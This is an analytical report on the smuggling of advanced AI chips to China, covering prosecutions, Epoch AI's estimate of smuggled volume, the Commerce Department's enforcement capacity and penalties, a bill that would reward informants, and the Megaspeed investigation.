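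In August 2025 the compliance staff returned and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies, non-working replicas standing in for machines already in China, and that the buyer paid for one auditor's entertainment elsewhere during the visit. Several days later the Bureau of Industry and Security asked Super Micro to hold all shipments to the buyer. When the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared dummies again, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between boxes, and a surveillance camera filmed them. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

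Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea establishes that he helped to divert servers to China, but not how many went or what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

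Detection was the slowest part of enforcement in this case. The Bureau asked for a hold within days of the August audit, and prosecutors brought charges about seven months later, which is quick for a case spanning several countries. But by then the buyer had been ordering for more than a year, and the only people checking on it worked for the company selling to it.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the other prosecutions

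In Operation Gatekeeper, federal prosecutors in Houston described a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers at an American warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN". One company in the case, Hao Global, has made a plea deal, which indicates that 1,776 H100s apparently reached China. At about $25,000 each, the price implied by two other smuggling cases, those chips would have cost about $44 million, so the admitted part of the case is much smaller than the $160 million total.

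The limits of American jurisdiction explain less here than in the Super Micro case, because American investigators can search a warehouse in the United States without another government's consent. The government also sent mixed political signals. The Justice Department announced the operation on 8 December 2025. President Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026).

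More cases followed in 2026. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, and alleged that 74 servers with Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips had entered China. On 1 October, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that he allegedly sent servers worth more than $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. If the charge is true, an operation of that size stayed out of public view for about two years after its last shipment.

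### How Epoch AI estimated the total

Court cases cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) tries to estimate the rest. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so the number diverted and the number resold should be roughly equal. Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate each number separately and combine the results. The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show how the totals spread.

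Epoch AI begins its diversion estimate with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding those in which the smugglers are known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000) account for almost nine-tenths of that total. Epoch AI then lowers the figure because some allegations may be wrong or exaggerated. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, as did between none and all of the chips that Megaspeed seems to be missing. It also reduces the whole list by about a fifth to allow for inaccurate reporting.

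Epoch AI then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of the total. It bases this partly on studies that put the detection rate at about 25 per cent for tax evasion and about 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit goods, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. Its 90 per cent range for the rate is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

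The estimated total depends heavily on that guess, as rough arithmetic shows. Applying the middle value for each discount reduces the list from 282,000 to about 153,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing by a detection rate of 25 per cent gives about 610,000, not far from the simulated median of 530,000. A rate of 10 per cent would give 1.5 million. A rate of 60 per cent gives 255,000 and 80 per cent gives 190,000, so the discrepancy between the two ranges mainly affects the lowest plausible total.

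Epoch AI bases its resale estimate on the number of vendors in China and how many chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the US had also banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules. One reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in those months. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and scales up its estimate to include the rest.

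| Epoch AI's estimate, to the end of 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is surprisingly high, given that Epoch AI puts more weight on diversion, which has the lower median. This is because both distributions have a long tail of very large totals. When the simulation averages a draw from each, occasional huge values pull up many of the averages. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is reasonable to the extent that the two estimates are independent. But they rely partly on the same press reports, and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of the chips on sale in mid-2025 came from the Super Micro scheme.

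The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of all AI compute in China, with an interval from roughly a fifth to more than half. The Lui case became public after Epoch AI published its list, which doesn't include his name. At $25,000 per H100, $300 million would buy about 12,000 chips, so the case confirms that the list was incomplete but accounts for only a small part of the undetected smuggling assumed in the model.

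### Two comparisons

CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 for the same year. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents (103,000 for CNAS and 159,000 for Epoch AI) because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were the older A100s.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the estimates are not independent. Epoch AI took its method for the resale side, and several of the numbers, from CNAS. A ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 also starts from the CNAS figure. CNAS gathered some evidence of its own by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably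 unreliable.

Customs statistics offer a more independent check. Two countries should record roughly the same trade between them, one as exports and the other as imports. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a summary in its *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce such a gap if exporters disguised the servers when they left Malaysia and importers, who had less to hide, declared them honestly in China.

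There are innocent explanations for part of the gap. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may never enter Malaysia's export figures, and the two customs services may classify or value the same machine differently. Not every server contains AI chips. If the whole $3.2 billion were smuggled AI servers, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents at Super Micro's prices, or perhaps 90,000 to 120,000 at the higher black-market prices. Both estimates are well below Epoch AI's median for all routes combined, but either would be a large amount for a single country, and neither depends on an assumed detection rate.

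### Visible buildings, invisible boxes

Sastry and colleagues' claim that compute is detectable holds for large data centres but not for a server in transit, which draws no power, gives off no heat and, inside its crate, looks like any other server. Weight has also been a small obstacle to smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in 2025 that AI systems were too big to smuggle and told reporters that a Blackwell system weighed nearly two tonnes, but a defendant in the Taiwanese case asked in a text message for the driver to bring a forklift, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

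Customs officers can open only a few of the boxes that pass through. In June 2026 Malaysian officers found 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*). They found another 30 in October and linked both shipments to one syndicate (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). The two seizures were worth about $25 million, less than 1 per cent of the gap in the trade figures for the previous two years. Malaysia has required permits for such shipments only since 2025, so its officers may well get better at finding smuggled servers.

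Smuggled chips are easier to trace through documents than by following the physical shipments, but the documents usually come too late to stop a shipment. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced chip diversion using six months of open government records and concluded that its totals almost certainly understated the true volume.

Large data centres are hard to hide, so it is still possible to notice when a buyer doesn't have one big enough for its chips. The chips that OBON allegedly bought would have filled about 10,000 eight-chip servers. An H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the servers would have needed around 100 megawatts before cooling, and newer chips need more. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, American officials say that OBON had nowhere near this capacity and that Nvidia should have noticed. All of Thailand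 had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, and OBON's 2024 announcement had described a small data centre in Bangkok.

Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". It said that start-ups can borrow against servers and use the money to secure data-centre space. It added that American companies follow the law as it stands, not as critics would like it to be.

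The point about financing is partly plausible, since developers do order chips before a building is ready. That could explain a few months of delay, but it is a less plausible explanation when a buyer keeps ordering for more than a year while the earlier machines sit in a warehouse losing value. Gregory Allen, then a researcher at CSIS, says four Nvidia executives told him in the spring of 2025 that the company applied this test, checking whether customers had the power to run their chips. Nvidia's trade compliance team has about three dozen people, out of 42,000 employees. On 30 November 2026, the company promised to appoint a chief compliance officer and to require location software on servers sold abroad.

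The government bears some responsibility for the legal situation Nvidia described in its reply. Washington had planned or considered chip controls on Thailand three times, once specifically because of smuggling, but had not gone ahead. In 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a global rule that would have required permits for exports to Thailand. OBON's server imports had climbed steeply in the weeks before that rule was due to take effect. If a licence had been required, an official could have asked for proof of a power supply before the servers left. The Commerce Department had the authority to require licences, since it did so in November 2026. The failure to detect the diversion therefore resulted partly from officials' decision not to require applications that would have drawn their attention to the buyer.

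### Whether the controls leak too much to work

These numbers could mean that the controls have largely failed. If a third of China's AI compute is contraband, smuggling has been one of its main sources of supply, including of some of the best chips. Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which no Chinese maker can match. Its median estimate of total smuggled compute is about equal to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. That would be enough to supply one leading laboratory, and CSIS thinks that being able to do so matters more than the national total.

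Defenders of the controls compare the same 660,000 H100-equivalents with the world's total AI compute, of which they made up only about 3 per cent. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling also costs more, and Huang himself pointed out that smugglers lose access to Nvidia's parts and repairs.

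Sales of the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, give some idea of how much China would have bought under open trade. Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the ban of April 2025 and got the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s. At $25,000 each, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because the H20's fast memory makes it more useful for running models than its arithmetic speed suggests. Still, the shortfall of about 500,000 H100-equivalents is of the same order as everything smugglers are thought to have brought in, and Chinese firms with that much to spend would presumably have bought more if they could.

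The controls have probably reduced China's compute substantially, though by much less than intended. Tightening them can also increase smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 2024 to 2025, and it attributes part of the increase to the ban on the H20, which led buyers who had been content with that legal chip to buy better ones on the black market.

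## The agency that enforces US chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security is mainly responsible for stopping chip smuggling. It had fewer than 600 staff in 2024 and also polices exports of everything from firearms to fracking equipment. Its critics and its own leaders agree that it has too few people. The shortage is partly a result of political choices, because Congress gave the Bureau less money than the White House requested, and the Bureau lost or pushed out many of its experienced staff.

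### From writing rules to punishing violations

The Bureau decides which goods need an export licence and for which destinations. It also runs the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms generally cannot supply without a licence. Additions to the list rose from 185 in 2013 to 465 in 2023, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

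When an exporter applies for a licence, the Bureau has nine days for an initial review and can then refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, and up to two committees of officials settle any disagreement. The Bureau must decide the application or send it to the president within 90 days, although this period can be paused while the applicant answers questions.

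Officials may visit the buyer before approving a licence, in a pre-licence check, or after delivery to confirm that the goods are where they should be. If they suspect a violation, the Bureau's special agents investigate. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the Bureau can impose civil penalties itself, while the Justice Department prosecutes people who knowingly broke the rules, often at the same time.

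### Money and people

Between 2013 and 2024 the Bureau's budget roughly doubled, a rise of 52 per cent after inflation, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But GAO found that 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office whose mission is instead to keep risky foreign technology out of American supply chains. The unit that writes export rules and reviews licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Over the decade to 2023, the number of applications it processed rose by 53 per cent, which took the annual load per position from about 114 to about 174.

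In 2024, Gregory Allen argued in CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* that the agency's budget of just under $200 million was far too small to enforce the controls worldwide. By then, reporters had found at least eight AI chip smuggling networks, each of which had made deals worth more than $100 million.

The budget has grown since then, mostly for enforcement. The figures in the table come from congressional testimony and budget documents. They are for fiscal years, which begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

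| Fiscal year | Whole Bureau | Enforcement unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $191 million | $87 million |
| 2026, approved | $235 million | $122 million |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million |

According to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters 2026) and the law firm's guide, the administration requested a 2026 budget increase of 123 per cent for the enforcement unit, and Congress approved an increase of 23 per cent for the whole Bureau. The enforcement unit's own budget rose by about 40 per cent, roughly a third of the increase the administration had requested.

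In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony as head of the Bureau, Kessler (2026) asked for enough money for 2027 to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. The request was still before Congress in late November 2026.

The Bureau's staff, however, has shrunk. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that head count had fallen by 101, or 19 per cent, since 2024 (republished by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*). Since 52 of the 585 positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, this would have left the Bureau with about 430 people. Turnover among the staff who write rules and review licences was nearly 20 per cent. The Bureau hoped to add 100 people by July, but in November it still had fewer than 200 special agents, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026).

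Very few of these people work abroad, where most diversion happens. At a hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said only 11 export control officers were conducting end-use checks overseas (Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*). In July, Kessler said there were 25 enforcement officials overseas. His figure may include unfilled posts or staff with other duties, since press reports in November still put the number of agents abroad at about a dozen.

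### What the end-use checks cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed at embassies and consulates did 88 per cent of them. If there were 11 such officers, each averaged almost 150 checks, or about three a week, across every kind of controlled good. That leaves little time to go through a data centre and match serial numbers against an order for thousands of servers.

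Only 54 of the checks took place before the Bureau approved a licence. It processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, so fewer than one in 500 led to such a visit. The other 1,786 checks came after shipment, when an officer can discover that chips are missing but is unlikely to recover them. Until November 2026, most sales of AI chips to countries such as Malaysia did not require an application that could have prompted an earlier visit.

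Some checks expose suspicious buyers. ALX Solutions, a Californian company, failed one in Singapore. Prosecutors accuse its operators of sending AI chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. But smugglers will go to great lengths to pass these checks, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show, and an officer who visits three sites a week is easier to fool than one who can spend longer at each site.

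The total number of checks is also a poor measure of whether officials chose the right shipments. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concluded in June that the Bureau "has not taken adequate action" to enforce controls for China and Hong Kong. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi 2026), a commentary by a former inspector general of another agency, says that officials were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. In November the inspector general opened another evaluation, which covers how the Bureau oversees advanced chips.

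### Why penalties do not measure compliance

The Bureau's leaders prefer to cite penalties, which rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Much of this increase came from Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips. Cadence paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025 and forfeited another $45 million in a parallel settlement. The remaining civil penalties totaled $13 million, compared with $10 million in 2024.

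Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that civil penalties were already double the 2025 total, but the toolmaker Applied Materials alone had agreed to pay $252 million.

The number of indictments, which is less sensitive to a single large settlement, rose by 45 per cent, from 112 to 162. But many of the Bureau's cases have nothing to do with AI. Its list of convictions for fiscal 2025 includes a heroin and fentanyl dealer who had sent drones to Mexico, and a man who filed false export papers for a stolen-vehicle ring.

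Even a total that covered only AI chips would not measure compliance. Fines might rise because more firms broke the law, because agents caught more of them, or because officials demanded more from each. If every exporter obeyed the rules, the Bureau would collect nothing. Penalties also come late. Greg Lui was arrested in October 2026 over shipments from 2023 and 2024. Nobody has a count of the offences to compare with the penalties, as Holland had for street vendors.

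The jump in penalties might still be evidence of stronger political will, because it came in a year when the Bureau had about the same budget and fewer staff. This pattern would be expected if only the leaders' orders had changed. The rise in indictments supports this interpretation somewhat, but the rise in fines is much weaker evidence. Investigators and lawyers may spend years preparing a large settlement, so its date is a poor guide to how willing officials were to enforce the law that year.

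### When smuggling pays

A simple calculation shows how the size of a fine and the chance of punishment work together. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and resells them in China for $150 million, a gain of $50 million. If the authorities punish the smuggler, the gain is lost and a fine has to be paid as well. With p as the chance of punishment and F as the fine in millions of dollars, the expected gain is

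(1 − p) × 50 − p × F

Smuggling is profitable when p, the chance of punishment, is below 50 / (50 + F), where F is the fine. Under current law, the maximum civil fine for a sale of this size is twice the value of the transaction, so F is 200 and smuggling is profitable if the chance of punishment is below 20 per cent. David Peters, the Bureau's head of enforcement, suggested to Congress that the maximum should start at four times the value. That would raise F to 400 and lower the break-even chance to about 11 per cent.

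A heavier fine can therefore partly replace detection. If the maximum fine doubled, the Bureau could deter this smuggler with little more than half the previous chance of punishment. Congress would have to change the law, and officials would have to be willing to impose the higher fines on important American companies, but the Bureau would not need more inspectors. This approach has limits, because if the chance of punishment were only 1 per cent, the fine would have to be almost 50 times the value of the sale.

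The result also depends on the black-market price. If the servers sold for twice what they cost, the break-even chances would be 33 per cent under current law and 20 per cent with the higher maximum. Better enforcement may raise the price by making chips scarcer, which would increase the reward for the remaining smugglers.

Nobody knows the real chance of punishment. Epoch AI's central assumption is that journalists and investigators have noticed about a quarter of all smuggling, but many of those cases may never lead to a penalty. If half did, the chance of punishment would be 12.5 per cent. Smuggling would then be profitable at either resale price under current law, but only at the higher price with a fourfold fine.

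The model leaves out prison, which probably frightens an individual smuggler more than a fine does, though it only deters people whom American authorities can arrest. Convictions in the Bureau's cases brought 2,668 months of imprisonment in fiscal 2025, and Wally Liaw and his co-defendants in the Super Micro case face up to 20 years.

It also assumes that the smuggler can pay. A shell company with $10 million can lose no more than that, whatever penalty the law allows. With F at 10, smuggling is profitable until the chance of punishment reaches 83 per cent, and raising the legal maximum does not change that.

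Higher fines would therefore mostly affect firms with money, such as chip designers, server makers and toolmakers. The existing limit already matters for them, since Peters said the Applied Materials penalty was the maximum the law allowed. A supplier that faced a larger fine might check its customers more carefully, which would hinder shell companies that cannot be fined effectively themselves. But Peters also warned against discouraging companies from reporting their own violations. A firm that discovers an illegal sale may not report it if the fine would be too large.

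### Paying insiders to report violations

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would increase the chance of detection by paying people who already know about smuggling. The Senate passed it without objection on 20 May 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill of the same name in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. Under the Senate text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), someone whose original information led to a fine could receive between 10 and 30 per cent of what the government collected.

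In the example above, the informant would receive between $20 million and $60 million from a maximum fine of $200 million, and the upper end is more than the smuggler's entire profit. A scheme on this scale needs brokers, warehouse workers and shipping agents, and each would have a strong reason to inform on the others. The person who packed the crates also knows where they went, which an inspector would struggle to learn from a few hours in a warehouse.

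Rewards would also help the Bureau get information from abroad. Informants would not have to be American citizens and could report anonymously through a lawyer, although they might have to identify themselves to collect the money. A warehouse worker in Malaysia could send photographs, and the Bureau would not have to ask the Malaysian government to permit an inspection.

The bill treats compliance staff differently because companies rely on them to find problems internally. They could usually claim a reward only if 120 days had passed since they told their company, or if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that reporting was necessary to prevent serious financial harm. If a compliance employee at Super Micro had reported the problem internally when the company audited its suspicious customer in October 2024, the waiting period would have ended in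 February 2025. Prosecutors say the shipments worth $510 million began leaving for China in late April.

Shell companies limit this scheme too. The award is a share of the fine collected, so information about a company that cannot pay may earn nothing, even if it leads agents to a warehouse full of chips. The largest rewards would go to people who report wealthy firms. Informants abroad would also have weaker protection. A worker whose employer retaliates could sue in an American court for reinstatement and double back pay, but that would be of limited use to someone living in Shenzhen.

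The Bureau would still need investigators to handle informants' reports. It would have 60 days to judge whether each report was credible and, if it was, would then have to open a formal investigation. Kessler says his officials already have more cases and leads than they can handle. The bill partly addresses this by putting fines from cases based on informants' reports into a fund that would pay for reviewing reports and, once all awards had been paid, for other enforcement. But the first fines could take years to arrive, and until then the Bureau would have to pay for the programme out of its existing budget.

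### Slow licences

The Bureau's other large task, licensing, has also slowed. The average application took 38 days in fiscal 2023, but 60 days in calendar 2024 and 62 in 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated an average of 76 days for its members' exports to allies in the first half of 2025. That average covers older chips as well as advanced ones, so it does not show how long licences for AI chips take.

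Some exporters wait much longer than the official average. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026, and 56 per cent reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Those with China as a main market had a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the rest. The sample is small, and CSIS recruited it through industry associations that want faster licences. But the official average covers only applications that the Bureau has finished processing, so one that officials have held for a year does not count until they decide it.

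At least some of the delay seems to have been deliberate. According to Bloomberg's sources, soon after the Trump administration took office, licensing officers received an order to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted for months. Kessler has since insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, they said, although the Bureau handles more than a hundred a day and his predecessors rarely intervened. Several exporters told CSIS that applications for China were waiting at the final stage for guidance from the Bureau's leaders.

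A hold at that stage suggests that senior officials chose to impose it. A person familiar with the Bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and said the number of licences processed fell partly because of a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent drop in applications.

Slow licensing harms exporters, and more than half of those surveyed had lost business. But it does not necessarily weaken the controls, because chips stay out of China while an application is pending. Even when the written rule allows case-by-case approval, a delay can act as a temporary ban.

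### Whether more money would be enough

The simplest explanation for the Bureau's poor enforcement is that it lacks resources. Licence applications have grown but the licensing staff has not, which supports this explanation, though agency heads tend to offer it when they are asking for money. It is much less clear how large the Bureau should be. Kessler said that enforcement should be "orders of magnitude larger" while asking for slightly more than twice as many positions. GAO found that the Bureau had made no comprehensive long-term staffing plan since 2016 and did not provide the analysis behind its annual requests.

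Others think the Bureau has not used the resources it has. After a Senate inquiry into how American chips reached Russian weapons, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that Congress had to provide more money but that it was "long past time" for the Bureau to use its existing powers fully, Newsday reported. In November 2026, a former official complained to CBS News of an "inexplicable refusal" over the previous year to use the available tools.

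There is also good evidence that the Bureau's leaders have weakened its expertise. By April 2026, ten of the twelve most senior jobs in the unit that handles rules and licences had changed hands since the start of 2025. At least 13 senior officials had left or been forced out, nine of them after ten or more years at the Bureau. An office that worked with allies on export controls was empty. In January, the head of the supply-chain office resigned after pressure from senior officials, according to *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The person familiar with the Bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

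In November, The Atlantic reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used the Bureau's agents as bodyguards at his homes and on his private jet, usually three or four at a time. The department said the assignments were temporary and that Lutnick faced an unusually high level of threats. The assignments took investigators away from their work while the Bureau was telling Congress it needed 290 more. But four agents are only about 2 per cent of the total, so this cannot explain much of the enforcement problem, and nobody has shown that it delayed a smuggling case.

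The administration has shown some will to enforce the controls. It asked for more enforcement money than Congress would give, and it has imposed record penalties. But its support is selective. The 2027 request would pay for hundreds of enforcement staff. The unit that reviews licences would gain 38 engineers and technical experts, mainly to support enforcement, and 40 analysts to work on tariffs. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a commentary for exporters, says the request does not mention reducing the licence backlog.

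Lutnick has defended spending on agents by saying that each brings in three to ten times their cost in fines, according to Mondaq. The enforcement unit's results for fiscal 2025 are near the low end of that range, with $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution on a budget of $87 million. Lutnick's argument is an effective one for funding, but it could encourage agents to pursue companies that can pay large fines and neglect the shell companies that move chips.

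Another explanation is that the Bureau gets too little help from the intelligence agencies. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) argues that the agencies cooperate with it case by case, and that policy trade-offs inside the government, more than technical limits, prevent a permanent arrangement. This is plausible, since an intelligence agency may not want to risk exposing a source for one smuggling case. But the article also says that the Bureau has too few secure facilities and classified workstations, which is an ordinary shortage of capacity.

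The Bureau has trouble sharing information even within the licensing system. It stores reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few officials at the Defense and Energy Departments can open. Energy officials told GAO that they do not always know when such a report exists. Some reviewers have recommended refusing a licence just to start a formal dispute, because the Bureau then has to share more of what it knows. Better computer systems would solve part of this problem, but they would not address the Defense Department's complaint that the Bureau removed agreed conditions from licences without consulting it. The Bureau defended the removals by saying that the conditions were redundant or did not apply.

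Political will has created enforcement capacity before. During the Cold War the CIA was deeply involved in enforcing export controls, and CSIS argues that this ability declined once the government had other priorities. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Congress gave the Bureau $22 million in emergency money, which paid for 57 temporary positions. The Bureau moved 56 of these people into permanent jobs, but not until fiscal 2024. The staff it has lost more recently will be harder to replace, because a new licensing officer needs years to gain the experience of an official who has spent a decade on semiconductors.

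## The Megaspeed investigation in Singapore and Malaysia

American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in 2024, but they did not blacklist it until November 2026. In the meantime it became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Investigators are examining whether it sent some of those chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and American prosecutors had announced no charges against it by late November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security noticed Megaspeed early, so a shortage of inspectors explains little of the delay. But the chips went mainly to Malaysia and Indonesia, where American agents need the host government's permission to inspect.

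### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to customers such as Alibaba. Until November 2026, American rules allowed this as long as the chips stayed outside China. The company began as part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming group, which sold it in 2023 to a firm owned by Alice Huang, who later became Megaspeed's chief executive. In November 2023, Huang's firm sold it to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who now runs it. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

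Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, says the company held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times as much, without explaining where the money came from. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) says Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the global permit rule that the Trump administration scrapped was due to take effect. The timing is weak evidence of smuggling, because an honest company that expected to need a permit would also have hurried.

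### Two years of investigation

The Commerce and Justice Departments published their account of the case in November 2026. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring systems detected signs of possible diversion. That September, American officials visited a data centre used by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and found some of the chips still in boxes. This made them suspect that the chips might be going to China, but they had no firm evidence, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting.

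In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On 24 June, the Bureau's agents and Singaporean officials carried out a check at the company and interviewed Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix still received large shipments of chips for another eight months, either from Nvidia or through third parties. Nvidia says the Commerce Department gave it permission. Malaysian trade records for November 2025 list at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million.

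In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asked the Bureau's investigators for a meeting and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Bureau's head, had permitted him to contact them. The investigators declined. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* says some of them feared that the contact could compromise the inquiry, since they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject. Kessler told them to follow the regulations. But Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* reports that staff had unusual instructions to route requests involving Nvidia through Kessler and not to mention Megaspeed in external communications.

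Late in 2025, the Justice Department asked the Bureau to pause its work. Nobody has established that Nvidia improperly influenced that decision. The government took no public action against Megaspeed until November 2026, when a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive drew political attention to the case. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, as The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports.

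### Why counting the chips did not settle the case

Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia's own tally left out about 50,000 of these, which Megaspeed had bought through server makers and other partners. At the average import price, those 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion.

Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed the chips were where they should be. A month later, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. It also said it had inspected other warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but would not say how many chips. Bloomberg found no clear evidence that Megaspeed had sent any of the chips to China.

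A physical count is useful only if the inspector knows how many chips there should be. Nvidia sells much of its hardware through partners, so an inspector who relies on an incomplete sales record can find every chip on the list and still miss thousands of others. The figure of 86,000 may come more from sales records than from what inspectors saw. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in Megaspeed's data centres, although Blackwells made up more than half of its imports. If that share refers to the number of chips, fewer than 68,000 of the imports were older models. Even with the few thousand Blackwells added, the data centres could not have held 86,000 chips.

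It is also hard to tell why chips are in storage. The owner may be holding them until a data centre has power, or until they can be shipped to China. Inspectors have to open the crates and read serial numbers, because a dummy server can look much like a real one and because an owner could otherwise move servers between sites to have them counted twice. Even a careful count is valid only for the day of the visit. Tom's Hardware reports that in other cases, smugglers removed the processors after an inspection.

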